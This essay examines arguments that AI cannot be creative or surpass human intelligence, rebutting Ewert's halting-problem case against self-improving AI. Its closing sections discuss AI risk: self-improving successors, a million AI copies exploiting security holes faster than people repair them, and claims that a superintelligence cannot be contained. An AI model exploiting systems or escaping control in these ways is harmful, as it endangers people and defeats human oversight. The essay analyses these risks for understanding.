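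The other result concerns minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the lowest total weight that connect every point in a network. Computers have long been able to find one quickly, but it was an open problem whether an algorithm that makes no random choices could always do so in time proportional to the size of the network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted such an algorithm on November 23, 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes their account of it in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's 6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

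This is the clearest of the three cases. OpenAI had given the model general training but had no such algorithm to put into it. The people who worked with the model on the problem credit it with the main ideas. Someone could still say that OpenAI had set up all the dominoes, but only by counting everything that goes into a mathematical education as part of the setup.

### What would persuade the skeptics?

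Marks and others at the Bradley Center argue more broadly against machine creativity. In a podcast conversation that Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* transcribes, Marks told Bringsjord that nothing he had seen really passed the Lovelace test. They discussed AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that went against all convention. Some people called the move creative, but Marks replied that AlphaGo was doing what its programmers had designed it to do.

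Bringsjord expected defenders of AI to point out that he calls such systems black boxes, which would seem to satisfy his third condition. He thought this argument would be "to some degree, dishonest", because the task is clear even if AlphaGo's workings are obscure. An algorithm for perfect play exists, and he said that given enough time and energy, Go is not a difficult game.

By that standard, proving the Riemann hypothesis isn't difficult either. A program that checked every possible string of symbols would eventually reach a proof, as it would for any provable statement. Bringsjord could fairly answer that an exhaustive search of Go is certain to end, whereas before November 2026 nobody knew whether a search for a proof would. But neither search could finish in any realistic time, and the achievement in both cases is succeeding without an exhaustive search.

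A novel of the right sort would impress Bringsjord. He admires how Flannery O'Connor, in *The Violent Bear It Away*, makes readers feel in just a few sentences what a character feels, and he knows of no algorithm, even in theory, for writing sentences like hers. A program could list every possible novel as easily as every possible proof, but nobody has a procedure for recognizing a great novel the way a computer can recognize a correct proof.

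Bringsjord would also need to verify that the machine had not stored the novel, or passages of it, in advance. In their conversation for Mind Matters, Marks and Mappouras said that checking an AI's output against everything it had learned from would be a monumental task. Famous open problems largely avoid this difficulty, because a complete proof would have been news as soon as it was published.

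Marks proposed an easier standard to Bringsjord. He would call AlphaGo creative if it could play checkers without additional programming. Bringsjord replied that this would only be problem-solving, not "genuine origination". He ranked what he calls MacGyver creativity higher, in which a machine takes something people made for one purpose and uses it for a completely different one, but he said even that is far from origination. Bringsjord would probably classify the proofs of 2026 as problem-solving too, though by that standard much of human mathematics is also problem-solving.

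Mappouras (2025), in *Turing Test 2.0*, looks for a criterion that depends on neither surprise nor the designer's ignorance. He divides a system's information into functional information F, which the system can use to do things, and non-functional information N, which it has but can't put to use. A system is generally intelligent if it can turn some part i of the second kind into the first:

i ⊆ N and i ∩ F = ∅ before, F′ = F ∪ i after

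The only help anyone may give the system is to tell it whether an attempt passed or failed. The system must then perform the new task consistently, so a lucky guess doesn't count. Mappouras's example is Alan Turing's work on the German Enigma code. Turing knew how the machine encrypted messages and had the intercepted messages. They contained recurring phrases, such as weather reports, which were of no use to him until he noticed the repetition and used it to decode the traffic much faster.

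Mappouras tested four systems from early 2025: GPT-4o, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4. All of them could describe the hands of a clock at half past six. When he asked for a picture, most of the clocks showed about ten past ten, as clocks in online photographs usually do. The systems also drew octagons when he asked for a hexagonal stop sign. ChatGPT sometimes did better after hints and corrections, but the improvement didn't carry over to a new conversation. Mappouras concluded that the systems had no understanding of their own answers. That conclusion goes too far, since many people can describe a horse accurately but can't draw one.

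Showing that the necessary information wasn't already functional is also hard. Mappouras infers this from how rare such pictures are online. He concedes that developers could make an AI succeed by adding suitable pictures to its training data, and he wouldn't count that success. A determined skeptic could dismiss any success by claiming that the training data included such pictures, so Mappouras also proposes tests that don't rely on guesses about the training data. He thinks a single pass on any valid test would be enough, and he regards the question as open. He told Marks that he saw no path to a creative AI but did not want a definition that ruled one out. Marks was more doubtful and suggested that the human intellect may go beyond computation.

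The spanning-tree algorithm is a better test of Mappouras's idea than a picture of a clock. He argues that if systems could only learn from teachers, they would pass on existing abilities without ever adding to the total. Scientific discoveries show that the total does grow, so people must be generating functional information. The same argument applies to the algorithm, which nobody had before November 2026. The three researchers who published it say that an AI generated its main ideas.

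Mappouras could object that the new ability has to last. Solving a problem does not by itself change a language model's network, so the model might have to rediscover the algorithm in a new conversation. Its developers could train the next version on the published paper, but Mappouras's rules forbid outside help, even from a paper built on the model's own ideas.

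## Ewert's halting argument, superintelligence and AI risk

Developers can train a new AI model on what an older one discovered. If each model helped to build a better one, the result might be the runaway process that Ray Kurzweil and others call the singularity. In "The Human Mind's Sophisticated Algorithm and Its Implications", his chapter in the Discovery Institute's 2023 collection *Minding the Brain*, Ewert argued that this process is impossible. He concluded that an intelligence can come only from a greater one. This resembles the conclusion drawn from conservation of information, but his argument starts instead from the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will finish or run forever.

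Ewert explained the chapter to Pat Flynn in a two-part podcast interview, which Mind Matters' *AGI, the Halting Problem and the Human Mind* discussed in February 2025. The August 2026 episode of ID the Future was a rebroadcast, so Ewert made his remarks about current AI before the AI proofs of 2026.

### How the argument works

In Ewert's simplest example of a program that never halts, step one is to dance a jig and step two is to go back to step one. If step two is instead to repeat step one a thousand times, the dancer eventually finishes. It is easy to tell whether these two programs halt, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine this for every program.

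Many harder questions can take the same form. The Goldbach conjecture is that every even number from 4 upward is the sum of two primes (for example, 88 = 17 + 71). A program can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halt at the first number that fails. If the conjecture is true, the program runs forever, so anyone who could tell whether it halts would know whether the conjecture is true. (Ewert's version starts at 2 and would halt at once, because 2 is not a sum of two primes.) The conjecture still appears to be open. Karazoupis (2026) treats it as unproved in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint posted on December 4.

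Ewert says that almost any cognitive problem can be restated as a halting question. That works for mathematics and logic, but one of his own examples of problem-solving is judging whether the sun is likely to rise tomorrow, which depends on evidence about the world (Mind Matters, *Dr. Winston Ewert*, a transcript of the interview's first part). A program could calculate a probability from the evidence and halt if the probability was high enough, but someone would first have to decide how to calculate it.

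People can answer some halting questions and not others, so Ewert calls them partial halting detectors. He takes these limits as a sign that people run on an algorithm. In the "busy beaver" game, for example, players look for the largest number that a program of a given length can produce before halting. People have solved this for very short programs but get stuck as the programs get longer.

On this view, building an AI means building another partial halting detector, and the builder has to make sure it is correct. Ewert points out that this is also a halting question, because a checking program can search all possible programs for one the detector gets wrong and halt if it finds one. As he describes it, the check catches only one of the two kinds of error. If the detector wrongly reports that a program never halts, running the program will eventually expose the mistake, but running it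 can't expose a wrong report that it halts. The gap is easy to close by allowing the detector to report "halts" only after it has run the program to the end.

Ewert then turns to Turing's proof, which uses a contrarian program that runs the detector on itself and does the opposite of what the detector predicts. He concludes that a detector can establish the correctness of a weaker detector, but not of itself or a stronger one. From this he infers that an algorithm can construct only algorithms less sophisticated than itself, an idea he told Flynn was "basically original to me".

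Ewert's *Programmer*, an excerpt from the chapter, concludes that people will build better and better AI but never any as intelligent as themselves. It also concludes that the singularity won't happen, because an AI can't build even a slightly more intelligent successor. Finally, it argues that the human mind can't have come from a process as simple as natural selection acting on random mutations, so it must derive from something more powerful. Ewert thinks the series of ever stronger algorithms must end in an intelligence that is not computational, because an endless series would explain nothing.

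### Is human reasoning an algorithm?

Ewert's view of the mind differs from that of many of his allies. Marks suspects that the human intellect goes beyond computation. Holloway, in Mind Matters' *Human intelligence as a halting oracle* (2018), suggested that people may be "partial halting oracles", which are not mechanical and which he says violate a form of conservation of information. Ewert's partial detectors, by contrast, can be ordinary programs. He thinks people who believe human reasoning can't be algorithmic mistakenly compare it with today's fairly simple algorithms rather than with all possible algorithms.

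The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose used the contrarian program to argue for the opposite view. If mathematicians recognized programs that never halt with an algorithm they knew never erred, they could write its contrarian program and see that it runs forever. The algorithm can't output that result, so it can't be the one they use. This reasoning rules out only an algorithm that mathematicians know to be free of error. They might use one whose correctness they can't confirm, or one that is sometimes wrong. Ewert said that Penrose had considered a very sophisticated algorithm but asked where it could have come from. Ewert answers that its origin is divine.

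He does exempt consciousness. In Mind Matters' *Is the Human Mind a Computer?*, he argued that a computer, as computer science defines it, is an abstract mathematical device and can no more have experiences than the quadratic formula can. He granted that physical computers might produce consciousness as a side effect. He also argued that the conscious mind must influence the brain, because otherwise it would be a strange coincidence that brains talk about consciousness. If so, human reasoning gets some input from outside the brain's computation, and a purely algorithmic model of that reasoning is incomplete.

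### Building a stronger detector

The contrarian program can be used to build the kind of successor that Ewert says is impossible. Let D be a detector that never gives a wrong answer but sometimes runs forever without giving one. The contrarian program C works as follows:

1. Run D on C.
2. If D reports "halts", loop forever.
3. If D reports "never halts", halt.

Either report would be wrong, and D is never wrong, so D gives no answer. C therefore never gets past its first step and runs forever, but D can't report that C never halts.

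Let D₁ be a program that reports "never halts" if given C and otherwise runs D. D₁ is correct whenever D is, and it answers one more question. A short program can write D₁ from the code of D, then D₂ from D₁ in the same way, and so on indefinitely, without needing a stronger detector at any stage. The claim in *Programmer* that an AI "cannot build a slightly more intelligent partial halting detector" is therefore false as stated.

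In the first part of the interview, Ewert said that anyone can add a new pattern to a detector, and he used this to argue that people don't have to be smarter than every possible algorithm. In the second part, on ID the Future, he said that the builder must somehow know that the addition is correct. A builder who could tell would already be that intelligent.

In this case the builder can know, because the reasoning about C applies to any detector that makes no mistakes, and it is enough to know that D makes none. The short program that writes D₁ works even without that knowledge, since D₁ is correct if D is, whether or not this has been checked.

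A detector can even be right about itself. Suppose someone adds one line to D, reporting that the new detector's own checking program never halts. If D made no mistakes before, the only possible mistake is the new line. But the checking program could find that mistake only by finding that it had already halted, so it never halts and the line is correct. The same line would be false if added to a faulty detector, so its presence is no evidence that a detector is reliable. The example does show that giving the right answer is different from knowing that it is right. Ewert measures intelligence by whether the answers are right, but his reply to the objection depends on knowing that they are.

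People often build things they can't verify in the way Ewert requires. AlphaZero's developers couldn't outplay it, but they could see that it won. A builder can also try many changes, test them and keep the ones that work. Some mistakes will get through, but human mathematicians make mistakes too, and Ewert's argument is about detectors that never make any.

A stronger system's answers can also be checked one at a time. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain program never halts, and simple proof-checking software confirmed the proof that Alpöge and Claude found. That software could not have found the proof itself. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what it should, as Karazoupis demonstrated with a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture. In his version, the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6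 upward, and the proof passed all six of the checking programs he used. The pair was wrong for all but one of the 999,998 even numbers he then tested. But a reader can examine a short statement without being able to find, or even follow, a proof millions of lines long.

### What remains of the limit

A weaker version of Ewert's conclusion is true. Suppose a deterministic program receives no input and builds successors forever. Its original code determines everything they will ever report, so the whole line can be treated as a single detector that answers a question as soon as one successor does. If that detector never errs, it has its own contrarian program, and no successor will ever determine whether that program halts.

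But this limit is very high. Given unlimited time, a short program that lists every proof from the standard axioms of mathematics would settle nearly every halting question that mathematicians have settled. By Ewert's measure, it is about as powerful as all of human mathematics, though it is hopelessly slow. Its successors could be far more capable in practice without settling any question that it wouldn't eventually settle. The singularity is about what AI systems can do in years or days, so a limit that ignores time doesn't rule it out.

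The limit also doesn't hold for a system that receives outside data or uses chance. A successor that answered the unsettled question by tossing a coin would be right half the time. Real AI systems learn from text, experiments and corrections, which their original code doesn't determine. Evolution also involves random mutations and an environment, so the argument doesn't show that the human mind needed a more intelligent source.

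Ewert's reply does resemble a real problem, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They considered an AI that acts only when it can prove that the action is safe. Before it switches on a successor, it has to prove that whatever the successor proves to be safe really is safe. If both use the same axioms T, the AI needs T to prove, for each relevant statement φ, that

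if T proves φ, then φ is true.

By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, T can prove this only for statements φ that it can already prove. The AI therefore can't approve its successor's proofs in general before seeing them. It can approve a successor with weaker axioms, which can approve only a still weaker one, and so on. This is close to the decline that Ewert describes. But it applies to systems that require this kind of proof, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff treated it as a design problem and offered partial solutions. Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning about self-improving AI, did not conclude from the obstacle that such AI was impossible.

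One way around it is to do without certainty. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and keeps revising them. They proved that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from these probabilities while risking only a limited amount. If a fast program can generate a list of programs that never halt, the probability the algorithm gives to the nth program halting within a set number of steps approaches zero as n grows, even if the number of steps grows extremely fast with n. The algorithm also comes to trust its own future judgments in a precise sense. It is far too slow to be practical, but it shows that a program can form reasonable expectations about halting questions it can't settle, and about its own later reasoning, without first proving itself correct.

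### Approaching human ability

Ewert predicts that AI will get closer and closer to human ability without reaching it. He told Flynn that the arrival of ChatGPT fitted this prediction well, although the technology was better than he had expected. When Flynn asked whether a singularity would change his mind, he said it would, but added that this would be the least of his concerns.

OpenAI has since published figures on how well its coding agents do AI research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates for tasks that agents completed without human help:

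| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents did much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that runs finished models (25%). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development". In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that people still set the company's research priorities and judged which results to pursue. It also said the company was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. METR, an independent evaluator, has found similar growth in public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

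These figures are consistent with Ewert's prediction, but they are also consistent with AI being on its way to overtaking people. The two views differ only on whether the rise will stop short of human ability, and Ewert doesn't say when or at what level it should slow down. A success rate of 46% doesn't mean that an agent is 46% as capable as a researcher, since researchers fail at some tasks too.

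Mathematics is a better test because halting questions apply to it most directly. Ewert said in 2025 that people were "absolutely" smarter than current algorithms, but by November 2026 the mathematician Kit Yates expected people to remember the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as the moment they realized AI had overtaken them in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours" (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

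Ewert could reply that people would have found the proof eventually, but if human ability includes everything people might discover with unlimited time, almost no achievement by an AI could count against his prediction. Detectors also don't form a single scale from weak to strong, because two detectors may each settle questions that the other can't. An AI could be ahead of people in some fields and behind in others, which would make it neither above nor below human level.

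### Which dangers would remain?

If Ewert were right, arguments about AI risk that depend on systems far more intelligent than people would fail. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic and discussed the possibility of AI that improves itself. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules because he was concerned about the dangers of accelerating progress. If AI could not exceed human intelligence, the most extreme of these dangers would disappear, but progress towards human level could still be very fast.

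AI could be dangerous even if Ewert's prediction is right. His prediction allows for AI systems almost as capable as their makers, and the halting argument doesn't limit how fast they run or how many copies exist. A million copies of an AI that is a slightly below-average programmer, working day and night, could find and exploit security holes faster than people could repair them. They could also do a great deal of AI research before reaching the limit he predicts.

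Other researchers have applied computability theory to the control of AI. Mind Matters reported that, in a paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, they concluded that people could not contain a superintelligence because they would need to simulate something they couldn't comprehend. Turing's theorem rules out a single test that would correctly sort all programs into harmful and harmless ones. But that limit applies to simple programs as much as to superintelligent ones, and it doesn't stop engineers from choosing a design they can check.

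People at the Bradley Center see more danger in how people use AI than in AI itself. In ID the Future's *A Dose of Engineering Realism Over AI Hype* (2026), Marks interviewed the engineer Donald Wunsch, who argues in a recent paper that artificial general intelligence is nowhere near. According to Marks, the paper places the greatest dangers in "human misuse, poor policy, and concentrated power". Wunsch also described how a former student's small company built a program that won a simulated dogfighting contest against large defense contractors, then beat a human pilot. Such a program is dangerous in the wrong hands even if it can only fly dogfights.

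Job losses don't require superhuman AI either, and Ewert has written about them for Mind Matters. In one essay, he argued that the Luddites, who broke machinery during the Industrial Revolution, were not simply opposed to technology and that people facing automation today could learn from them. In another, he proposed new institutions, such as insurance against a job becoming obsolete. He thought people would find an excellent solution if they were free to experiment, but saw a great danger that those who benefit from the current arrangements would use their influence to block it.
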